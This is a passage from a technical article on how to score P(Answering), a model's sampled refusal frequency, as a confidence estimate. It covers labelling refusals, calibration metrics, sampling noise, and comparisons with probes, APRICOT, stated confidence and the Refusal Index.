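The rows use the same model and estimates and differ only in how they treat refusals. Labeling refusals wrong raises AUROC because it moves question 7, which the model could answer, from the right answers to the wrong ones, where a fairly low estimate increases AUROC. Dropping refusals lowers AUROC by removing three wrong answers with low estimates.

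Labeling refusals as wrong largely determines the ECE. One reason to label them this way is that a refusal leaves the user without an answer. Pan and colleagues count refusals as incorrect outputs in their formal definitions, although they use forced answers to compute the Refusal Index. They also report AUROC for P(Answering) against "correctness labels" without specifying how they labeled refusals.

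For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers, $q_i$ the probability that it gives a correct reply, and $e_i$ the probability that it gives an incorrect one. Every answer is either correct or incorrect, so

$$p_i = q_i + e_i$$

The chance of a correct reply can therefore never exceed the chance of a reply. P(Answering) will look overconfident on every question where the model is ever wrong, and it can't look underconfident on any. Because no gap is ever negative, the absolute values in the formula for ECE make no difference, and neither do the bins:

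$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar p_b - \bar q_b) = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar e_b = \bar e$$

A bar with a subscript marks the average over a bin, and $\bar e$ is the average over all the questions, which is the share of replies that are incorrect. For example, in the three imaginary questions used earlier to illustrate P(Answering), the grader marked 3, 21 and 2 of the 100 replies to each question incorrect. The gaps between P(Answering) and the share of correct replies are 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03, 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 and 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Their average, 0.087, is also the share of incorrect replies, 26 out of 300.

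The result is exact when the evaluator takes P(Answering) and accuracy from the same replies, and approximate when the labels come from a separate run. In the ten-question example, ECE is 0.28 even though only two of the ten replies were incorrect, because the model answered six questions while the estimates predicted 6.8.

With this label, ECE is an error rate. On SimpleQA, P(Answering) would have an ECE of about 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.75 for o4-mini, regardless of how well each model chose which questions to decline. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score of 0 on both ECE and the Brier score.

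AUROC suffers from a similar distortion. Imagine a model that always answers half the questions and always refuses the rest, but picks them without any knowledge of which it would get right. Its accuracy is 50% on both halves. If refusals count as wrong, then out of every 100 questions:

- 25 are correct, all with a P(Answering) of 1.
- 25 are incorrect answers, also with a P(Answering) of 1.
- 50 are refusals labeled wrong, with a P(Answering) of 0.

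A randomly chosen correct item has the same P(Answering) as a third of the wrong items and a higher one than the other two thirds, so AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, or 0.83, for a model that refuses at random. When P(Answering) is scored against forced answers, 25 of the 50 right answers have a value of 1 and 25 have 0, and the 50 wrong answers split the same way. The right answer has the higher value in a quarter of the pairs, the lower value in a quarter and the same value in half, so AUROC is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5.

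The same argument works for any refusal rate. If the model answers a share $s$ of the questions and is right on a share $g$ of either group, labeling refusals wrong gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{s(1-g)}{2(1-sg)}$$

| Share refused at random | Accuracy | AUROC, refusals labeled wrong | AUROC, forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.97 | 0.5 |
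| 68% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the refusal rate and the accuracy on attempted questions that Pan and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. A model with those rates could get an AUROC of 0.85 by refusing at random, so a high AUROC with this label is weak evidence that a model's refusals depend on what it knows.

Refusals inflate AUROC only if the model declines some questions more often than others. If it declined every question half the time, all the estimates would be equal and AUROC would be 0.5 with either label. If its refusal probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent of whether its answers were correct, AUROC would be 0.72 with refusals labeled wrong and half of the answers it gave correct.

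Dropping refusals avoids the inflation but leaves out the questions that matter most to P(Answering). For the random refuser, every remaining question would have an estimate of 1. Dropping them makes more sense when the aim is to test a score attached to answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring a fixed set of answers from Qwen3-14B. They left out abstentions and invalid replies, which reduced one test from 2,000 questions to 1,784 and another from 500 to 349.

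Other evaluations include a confidence for each refusal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, scores a refusal as 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly. But most refusals were on questions that asked models to look up words in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright, so the 25% often reflects a model's policy on copyright rather than its ignorance. *RefusalBench* (2025) has models answer from a supplied text and attach a confidence level to refusals as well as answers, then computes ECE separately for each. This suits a test where some questions can't be answered from the text and refusing is the right response, but SimpleQA has no such questions.

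For a test like SimpleQA, forced answers are the best label because they show what the model would have said had it not declined. But forcing requires a different prompt, which could itself change the answers. Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of prompts on the questions that a model answered under both. Correctness agreed more than 90% of the time between the prompts that allowed refusals, and they also report high agreement with the prompt that forced answers. Such agreement is weaker evidence when models are usually wrong, since two unrelated sets of answers that are each right 12% of the time would agree in correctness on 79% of questions. The check also can't cover questions that the model always declines when allowed to. Some models refuse even when told not to, and Pan and colleagues graded those replies as incorrect, which brings back the inflation unless such replies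 are rare.

### A model that never refuses

If a model never declines, P(Answering) is 1 for every question. All the questions fall into one bin with a confidence of 1, so ECE is the error rate. The squared error is 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is the error rate too. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. With an error rate of $e$, the Brier score's calibration term is $e^2$, its resolution is 0 and its base uncertainty is $e(1-e)$, which add up to $e$.

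GPT-4o came close to this in 2024. Wei and colleagues report that on SimpleQA it answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1.0%. Its average P(Answering) was therefore about 0.99. If refusals are labeled wrong, ECE is at least 0.990 − 0.382 = 0.608 for any choice of bins. Forcing it to answer the declined questions would raise its accuracy to at most 39.2%, so ECE would still be at least 0.598. The Brier score would be about 0.6, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.382 on every question.

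AUROC for GPT-4o is harder to predict because it depends on how the refusals were distributed. If the model always declined the same 1% of questions, AUROC against forced answers could not exceed 0.51. If it instead declined each question it would get wrong 1.6% of the time and never declined the others, the average refusal rate would still be 1%. Ten samples per question would then give an AUROC of only 0.58, but 100 samples would give 0.90, because the model would decline most of the questions it would get wrong at least once. Such a clean pattern is unlikely, but the example shows that a low refusal rate doesn't rule out good discrimination.

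A prompt can make almost any model answer nearly every question. Epoch AI's guessing-game instruction nearly eliminated refusals, so P(Answering) measured with it would be close to 1 and its ECE would be close to the error rate, even if the model could predict its own errors well.

### What few samples do to the scores

The formulas so far treat P(Answering) as known, but an estimate from S replies varies around the true probability $p$ with a variance of $p(1-p)/S$. If the label comes from a separate reply, this variance adds directly to the expected squared error:

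$$E\big[(\hat p - y)^2\big] = (p-y)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{S}$$

Weather forecasters know this problem well. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that predict rain serves as the probability of rain. In *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) bring together several results on how the number of runs affects the Brier score. One is the formula above, averaged over all forecasts. Another is a correction that removes the extra error without knowledge of $p$. On average, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is too small by a factor of $(S-1)/S$, so the quantity to subtract for each question is

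$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{S-1}$$

For the ten questions, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ averages 0.124, and dividing by 9 gives 0.014. The corrected Brier score is 0.196 − 0.014 = 0.182, which estimates the score under unlimited sampling. Ferro and colleagues also give a version of the correction for any number of samples. It predicts a score of 0.184 with 100 replies per question, so 90 more replies per question would give nearly all of the improvement possible from more sampling. The formula also allows a fair comparison between a model sampled 10 times and one sampled 100 times.

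Without the correction, the Brier score can rank a worse forecasting system above a better one. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event that happens a quarter of the time and is forecast from a single run. A system that predicts the event at random a quarter of the time matches the event's true frequency, but its average score is 3/8. A system that never predicts the event scores 1/4, which is better. Similarly, when P(Answering) is estimated from few samples, the uncorrected score favors models that always answer or always refuse over models whose refusal probabilities match their chance of being wrong. The bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. For the same event, the score is best when the system predicts it 17% of the time with four runs and 21% with eight.

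The corrected score describes the model's underlying probability of answering. If a product will draw ten replies and use the share of answers as its confidence, the uncorrected score is the right one, because sampling noise will affect that confidence too. The correction requires a fixed number of replies per question, at least two, so it doesn't apply if the evaluator stops early when the first replies agree.

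Noise also bends the reliability diagram. Suppose that the true values of P(Answering) are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that calibration is perfect, so the model is right on 70% of the questions it answers 70% of the time. Now look at the questions with ten answers out of ten. A question with a true probability of $p$ has a chance of $p^{10}$ of ending up in this group, so the group's average true probability is

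$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{10}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp} = \frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92$$

Questions answered in all ten samples have an estimate of 1, but the model gets only 92% of them right, so the group looks overconfident. Questions answered in none of the ten have an estimate of 0 but an average true probability of 1/12, so they look underconfident. With $k$ answers out of $S$ samples, the average is $(k+1)/(S+2)$, which is closer to one half than the estimate is, unless the estimate is already one half. The points on the diagram therefore tilt clockwise around the middle, as Ferro and colleagues describe for small ensembles.

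For this perfectly calibrated model, the expected scores on a very large test, with a separate bin for every possible estimate, are:

| Samples per question | Accuracy when all replies are answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.045 | 0.183 | 0.803 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.830 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |

With ten samples, an ECE of 0.045 would be entirely due to noise. The noise also hurts discrimination. It adds 0.017 to the Brier score, five sixths from lost resolution and one sixth from miscalibration.

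Drawing more samples is safer than replacing each estimate with $(k+1)/(S+2)$, because that formula is correct only if the true probabilities are spread evenly. If the model always answers half of the questions and is always right on them, and the true probabilities for the rest are spread evenly, the group with ten answers out of ten has an accuracy of 0.993. Changing its estimate from 1 to 0.917 would then make calibration worse.

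Taking more samples removes only sampling noise. Michael and colleagues describe a similar effect in models' stated confidence. As questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy, so models are most overconfident on the hardest questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones. At the hardest level of their test on ages at death, the average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. If a model's tendency to refuse responds just as weakly to difficulty, P(Answering) will show the same pattern even with unlimited samples.

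### Choosing a score

ECE is useful when readers need to interpret the estimates as percentages, and AUROC when they need only the order. The Brier score is the best single number for choosing between two estimates for the same model and questions, because it penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and a constant estimate doesn't automatically get the best score.

P(Answering) is the probability that a model answers, not that its answer is right, and a model can refuse sensibly without the two being equal. Suppose a model knows its exact chance of being right on every question, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It answers whenever the chance is above one half and refuses otherwise. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, no other policy does better. Yet its P(Answering) is 1 on questions where its accuracy averages 75%, and 0 on questions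 where forced answers would be right 25% of the time. ECE is 0.25, which looks like poor calibration, and AUROC is 0.75.

Researchers often report discrimination for estimates of this kind. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their study of answer agreement and stated confidence because ECE and the Brier score require numbers that are meaningful as probabilities. They note that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement can take only a few values, which depend on the number of samples. Pan and colleagues made the Refusal Index a measure of ranking because a prompt can easily change how often a model refuses. This changes any score based on the size of the gaps, but the order of the questions is harder to change.

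Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a model is deployed. Their point is fair when a model tells users it is 90% sure, but a refusal doesn't give users a probability. An evaluator who needs percentages can also get them from P(Answering) by measuring accuracy at each level on a separate set of questions. For the model that correctly estimates its own chances, replacing 1 with 0.75 and 0 with 0.25 brings ECE to 0 and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19, with no change in AUROC.

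Terven and colleagues did this kind of conversion with real data. They had Qwen3-14B judge whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, and used 500 other questions to turn its judgments into probabilities. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779. Training a separate scorer on 8,000 graded answers raised AUROC to 0.852, which rescaling alone could not have done.

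A conversion from scores to probabilities may not carry over to other questions. When Terven and colleagues applied the trained scorer to NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, without recalibrating it, AUROC was still 0.787. They then used the resulting probabilities to decide which answers to show, with a penalty for wrong answers that grew with the confidence required. On average, the system did slightly worse than one that declined every question. Changing the prompt could cause the same problem for P(Answering), even on the same questions, because it changes how often the model refuses.

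## Comparison with probes, trained calibrators and stated confidence

P(Answering) uses only the model's decisions to answer or decline. Most other confidence estimates are meant to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and some are learned from graded examples. This can make them better calibrated and reduce the compute needed for each new question, but a good score for one of them doesn't mean that the model declines when it should.

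### P(IK) and other probes

A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. For P(IK), the probe predicts whether the model will answer the question correctly. Probes need direct access to the model, so outside evaluators can't use them on most commercial models.

Kadavath and colleagues went further than a probe by adding an output layer to the model and fine-tuning the whole model to predict its own sampled accuracy. The layer reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, so it gives an estimate before the model starts answering. In a lighter version, Pan and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its hidden states.

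On new trivia questions, P(IK) from a model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864, but it transferred poorly. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, it had an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108.

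A probe can also succeed by learning which questions are hard in general. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the question. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 11 usable combinations of model and factual question set, but the average gap was only 0.07, and it was inflated by using the probe from the best of 21 depths. For the largest chat model on SimpleQA, the probe scored 0.853 and the word classifier 0.802.

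Some of what P(IK) captures seems specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

### P(True) and stated confidence

To measure P(True), an evaluator shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). It requires no training but does require token probabilities. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, requests the 20 most likely tokens and looks up the probability of "A" among them.

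Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks. This version takes more compute and probably uses some of the same information as answer agreement.

Stated confidence can be measured from text alone. The evaluator can ask for a number together with the answer, or show the model its answer afterwards and ask for a number from 0 to 100. The result can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.126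 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and choices, and −0.069 between numbers and choices.

Passing is a kind of refusal, and the models often passed when their stated confidence implied that they should answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so passing is better only when $p$ is below two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed in 26.8% of those cases.

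These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and some larger ones do much better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the four-option test described earlier, collected stated confidence from 15 commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Reasoning may also help. On Michael and colleagues' test about ages at death, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models.

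### APRICOT, a separate model that reads the reply

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced APRICOT, a separate model that estimates confidence from a question and the language model's reply. It works with commercial models because it needs only text, but someone has to train it for each language model:

1. Collect the language model's replies to many questions and grade them.
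2. Group questions with similar meanings, using an existing text encoder.
3. Give every question in a group the group's accuracy as its target. If the model got six of ten questions about football transfers right, all ten have a target of 0.6.
4. Fine-tune a small language model, DeBERTaV3, to predict the target from the question and reply.

Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on 12,000 questions from TriviaQA. For Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the probability of the reply and 0.52 for stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.72 and stated confidence 0.63, but APRICOT's ECE was worse, at 0.06 compared with 0.01. GPT-3.5 answered 85% of these questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 85% would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.13. Stated confidence also had a Brier score of 0.13, so its low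 ECE doesn't show that it was better than a constant. APRICOT's Brier score was 0.12.

A version of APRICOT given only the question still performed fairly well, although adding the reply improved it. Like the word classifier, it seems to learn partly which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### Reading the probability of a refusal token

The methods so far predict correctness. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, instead made the probability of refusal easier to measure. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model's probability for the refusal token estimates much the same thing as P(Answering), but it takes a single pass over the prompt instead of 100 samples.

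The token doesn't guarantee what follows. When the model began with the refusal token, a grading model judged 1,019 of 1,048 replies to be refusals. When it began with the answer token, 46 of 323 replies were refusals anyway. If these rates held for every question, a refusal-token probability of $t$ would imply

$$P(\text{refusal}) \approx 0.97\,t + 0.14\,(1-t)$$

so a token probability of 0.30 would correspond to a refusal probability of about 0.39. The rates probably do vary between questions. Many of the replies that began with the refusal token but still gave an answer were to requests for the model's opinions, where it disclaimed having any and then described the general consensus.

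Jain and colleagues measured calibration in three ways. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 before computing the token's probability lowered the error on all of them:

| What the ECE compares | Original | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability with how often the token appears | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Predicted refusal rate with actual refusals | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The same, adjusted for the model's lowest and highest refusal rates | 0.13 | 0.08 |

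All three compare predictions with the model's behavior, not with correct answers, so an adjusted ECE of 0.08 can't be compared with an ECE of 0.08 for APRICOT or stated confidence. A perfect score would show that the token predicts refusals, but the model could still be refusing the wrong questions.

Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the token can't measure how often the original model would have refused. The training examples covered unsafe, incomplete or impossible requests, not ordinary facts the model didn't know, so an evaluator would probably need different examples to use the method on SimpleQA.

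### The comparison on Qwen3-32B

Pan and colleagues compared P(Answering) with a linear probe for P(IK) and with APRICOT on one model, Qwen3-32B. They tested all three on the same held-out questions and used ten bins for ECE:

| Estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK), linear probe | 0.098 | Above 0.91 |
| APRICOT | 0.039 | Above 0.91 |
| P(Answering) | 0.122 | Above 0.91 |

The estimates ranked the questions about equally well but differed in calibration. P(Answering) had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), and its reliability curve fell below the diagonal at the high end. When P(Answering) was high, the model was correct less often than that value would suggest.

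Pan and colleagues describe both the probe and APRICOT as almost perfectly calibrated. That is fair for APRICOT, but the probe's ECE is much closer to P(Answering)'s than to APRICOT's. They don't give the number of test questions or a margin of error, so the 0.024 gap between the probe and P(Answering) could be partly chance. They also don't describe in the appendix what the mixed set of questions contained. Results for one model may not hold for others.

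The appendix also doesn't specify how the researchers labeled refusals, a choice that can greatly change ECE and AUROC. The source code in their supplementary materials may show how they did it. They may have counted refusals as wrong, since that would explain why P(Answering) has a high AUROC even though the model's Refusal Index on SimpleQA is a modest 0.34. An easier mix of questions could also explain it.

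If refusals did count as wrong, APRICOT could learn to recognize them, since it reads the model's output, and give them all a confidence of 0. Suppose the model refused 68% of the questions, as it did on SimpleQA with reasoning off. An ECE of 0.12 on the remaining 32% would then become at most 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.038 on the whole set, almost exactly the figure for APRICOT. The reported ECE therefore can't rule out that APRICOT was poorly calibrated on the answers, though it doesn't show that it was.

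### What the higher ECE shows

Pan and colleagues argue that P(Answering) is the most informative estimate, despite having the worst ECE, because it consists of the model's own decisions about whether to answer. A probe or APRICOT makes its predictions outside the language model and has no effect on what the model tells users, so it can be nearly perfect even if the model answers every question. If the model almost always answers a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right, it gives users many wrong answers, however well APRICOT can identify them. In their view, P(Answering) reveals this fault even when a trained calibrator has a low ECE.

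The main objection to this comparison is that the three estimates serve different purposes. Pan and colleagues trained the probe and APRICOT on graded answers to predict correctness. P(Answering) measures whether the model answers and was not trained to match anything. The ECE of the trained calibrators measures how accurately someone with labels can predict the model's errors, while the ECE of P(Answering) measures how far the model's willingness to answer differs from its accuracy. A better score on one task is therefore little evidence of performance on the other.

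For a fairer test of calibration, the researchers could use the calibrators' training questions to convert P(Answering) into a probability of being correct. Because P(Answering) already ranked questions about as well as the trained methods, this would probably remove much of its disadvantage in ECE. To test their point about behavior, they could train a probe to predict how often the model refuses, then compare its predictions with refusal frequencies on new questions. The appendix reports neither test.

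The overconfidence at high P(Answering) doesn't depend much on how refusals are labeled, because the model rarely refuses these questions. It shows that the model makes mistakes on questions it nearly always answers. The label matters more at lower values, where counting refusals as wrong necessarily puts the curve below the diagonal.

Even at the high end, the gap doesn't show that the model's estimates of its chances of being right are wrong. The imaginary model described earlier had the same kind of gap, although its estimates were exact. Calling the gap overconfidence assumes that the model should refuse a question as often as it would get it wrong.

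Pan and colleagues' argument therefore supports examining Qwen3-32B's refusals directly, since APRICOT's ECE of 0.039 is weak evidence that the model refuses well. The argument doesn't show that P(Answering) reflects the model's confidence more accurately than a probe does, because P(Answering)'s ECE of 0.122 describes only the model's policy for answering under one prompt.

### What "unbiased" means here

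In a table comparing the methods, Pan and colleagues mark sampled refusal frequency as unbiased and the probes, auxiliary models and stated confidence as biased. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the quantity it estimates. P(Answering) is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the model answers, whether the evaluator draws one reply or 100, if the grader identifies refusals correctly.

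P(Answering) is a biased estimate of the probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question 90% of the time, a third of its answers are correct, and it would also be correct a third of the time if it were forced to answer. P(Answering) would average 0.90, but the probability of a correct reply would be 0.30 and the accuracy of forced answers would be 0.33. More samples would not reduce either gap, because they would bring the estimate closer to 0.90.

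A trained probe has a better claim to being an unbiased estimate of the probability of being correct. With enough graded questions of the same kind as the test questions, a flexible enough classifier trained to minimize squared error will approach the true accuracy for each pattern of hidden states it can recognize. The same probe would usually be biased as an estimate of the refusal probability. The label in the table is accurate if its heading means "unbiased for how often the model refuses", which is what Pan and colleagues set out to measure.

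### Comparisons of other estimates

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement on the same tasks. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested them on Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.7. They also tested CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty from token probabilities by the disagreement among ten samples. The sets contain yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD 2.0), trivia and school mathematics (GSM8K):

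| Question set | Stated confidence, one reply: AUROC / ECE | Token probability: AUROC / ECE | Agreement, five replies: AUROC / ECE | CoCoA: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 / 0.183 | 0.673 / 0.203 | – | 0.687 / 0.160 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.836 / 0.122 | 0.758 / 0.149 | 0.844 / 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.841 / 0.147 | 0.793 / 0.134 | 0.841 / 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 / 0.335 | 0.838 / 0.104 | – | 0.786 / 0.081 |

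Stated confidence had the lowest AUROC on every set. In mathematics, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were correct. Token probability discriminated well and required only one reply. Sampling ten more replies for CoCoA didn't always improve discrimination.

The ECE values are harder to compare. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled token probabilities to between 0 and 1 using the range of values in the test set, so the same answer could receive a different confidence in another test set. The methods also scored different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 50% in the run with stated confidence and 61% in the run with token probability. The study doesn't cover refusals because the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and dropped replies they couldn't parse.

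Ghosh and colleagues made a closer match. They compared stated confidence (using the five labels), probes and agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Estimate | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

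In this study, stated confidence had the lowest ECE but was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score. The study didn't include P(Answering), but this result is the clearest example of why P(Answering) could be more useful than an estimate with a lower ECE. The comparison contains no refusals because the answer-or-pass format was a separate part of the study.

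In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline questions from PopQA, then forced an answer to each declined question. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70.4% of the questions and got 32.5% of those wrong. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence gave an error rate of 33.0% at almost the same coverage, 70.6%. The model's single decision to answer or decline therefore filtered out errors about as well as its stated confidence did. But the same instruction made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions, which left almost no answers to compare.

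For Llama, Zong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probability. Token probability had the lower ECE (0.443 against 0.533), but stated confidence was better at filtering out wrong answers. When each method selected 44.7% of the answers, 57.1% of those selected by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 60.5% for token probability.

Refusals can become a much better filter with training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives refusals a score of zero. They recorded what share of questions each trained model answered. They then withheld the least confident answers of the original, untrained model until it answered the same share. The table shows how many of the refused or withheld questions the original model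 had got wrong, averaged over three models and three factual question sets:

| Method | Share that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL's refusals | 84.3% |

The trained refusals were as selective as semantic entropy, and far more selective than token probability. TruthRL still led to fewer errors overall than semantic entropy, because training had also improved its answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL. The probe's cut-off is also much easier to adjust than a trained model's refusal rate.

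These estimates only partly overlap. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and calibrated token confidence in four models. Each measure helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

Apart from Pan and colleagues' test on Qwen3-32B, none of these comparisons includes the frequency of refusal over repeated samples. The results for single refusals are relevant but don't show how much repeated sampling would add. An evaluator choosing a method should therefore start with the quantity it estimates and the access it needs:

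| Method | Access needed | Labels for training | Cost per new question | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) or similar probe | Hidden states | Graded answers | One pass over the question | Probability that the model will answer correctly |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None | One reply and a short judgment | Probability that a proposed answer is right |
| APRICOT | Text | Graded answers | One reply and a pass through a small model | Probability that the reply is right |
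| Stated confidence | Text | None | One reply, sometimes a second for the number | The model's written probability of being right |
| Refusal token | Fine-tuning and token probabilities | Replies marked as answers or refusals | One pass over the prompt | Probability that the reply will begin with the refusal token |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | One reply | Probability of that exact wording |
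| Answer agreement | Text | None | Several replies, often five to ten | Share of replies that give the most frequent answer |
| P(Answering) | Text | None | 100 replies in Pan and colleagues' version | Probability that the model will answer |

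## P(Answering) as the yardstick for the Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues used P(Answering) mainly as a baseline for checking their Refusal Index. The index is an indirect measure that needs at most two replies per question, whereas measuring P(Answering) directly takes 100. If both put models in much the same order, evaluators can skip the repeated sampling.

To calculate the index directly, an evaluator would rank the questions by the model's probability of refusing them, rank them again by its probability of being wrong if it had to answer, and take Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

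### Two passes through the questions

The evaluator doesn't measure either probability. Instead, the method infers the correlation from one or two replies to each question:

1. Ask every question once with a prompt that allows refusals, and grade the replies.
2. Ask only the refused questions again with a prompt that forbids refusals, and grade those replies.
3. Count how many questions the model refused, how many it got wrong in either pass, and how many were both.
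4. Find the correlation that would produce these counts.

Pan and colleagues say the Refusal Index takes 2N replies for N questions, compared with SN for P(Answering), where S is the number of samples per question. The second pass covers only the refused questions, so the Refusal Index actually takes N × (1 + refusal rate) replies. Qwen3-32B refused 68% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, which gives 7,268 replies, about a sixtieth of the number required for 100 samples per question.

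Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 wrong once it has answered them all, including 320 that it had refused:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Answered at first | 280 | 320 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

If the refusals were unrelated to errors, about 240 of the 400 refused questions would have wrong forced answers. The actual number is 320, so the model tended to refuse questions it would have answered wrongly.

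To turn this excess into a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it inclines the model to refuse ($Z_R$) and one for how hard it is ($Z_W$). Both follow a standard normal distribution, and together they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The model refuses when the first score is above a threshold and is wrong when the second is above another. A refusal rate of 40% puts the first threshold at 0.253, and an error rate of 60% puts the second at −0.253. The correlation then has to satisfy

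$$P(Z_R > 0.253,\; Z_W > -0.253) = 0.32$$

The solution, known as the tetrachoric correlation, is $\rho = 0.523$. This is the correlation between the hidden scores, and the index is the correlation between their ranks. *Generation and Simulation of Synthetic Datasets with Copulas* (2022) gives the conversion for a bivariate normal distribution:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right) = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(0.262) = 0.51$$

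The two correlations never differ by more than 0.02, so the conversion matters little in practice.

A model with an index of 1 can still make errors. If all 400 refused questions had been among the 600 that the model would get wrong, its index would be 1, but it would still have given 200 wrong answers. The index has no meaning for a model that never refuses. Pan and colleagues' code returns 0 in that case, the same value that a model refusing at random would get.

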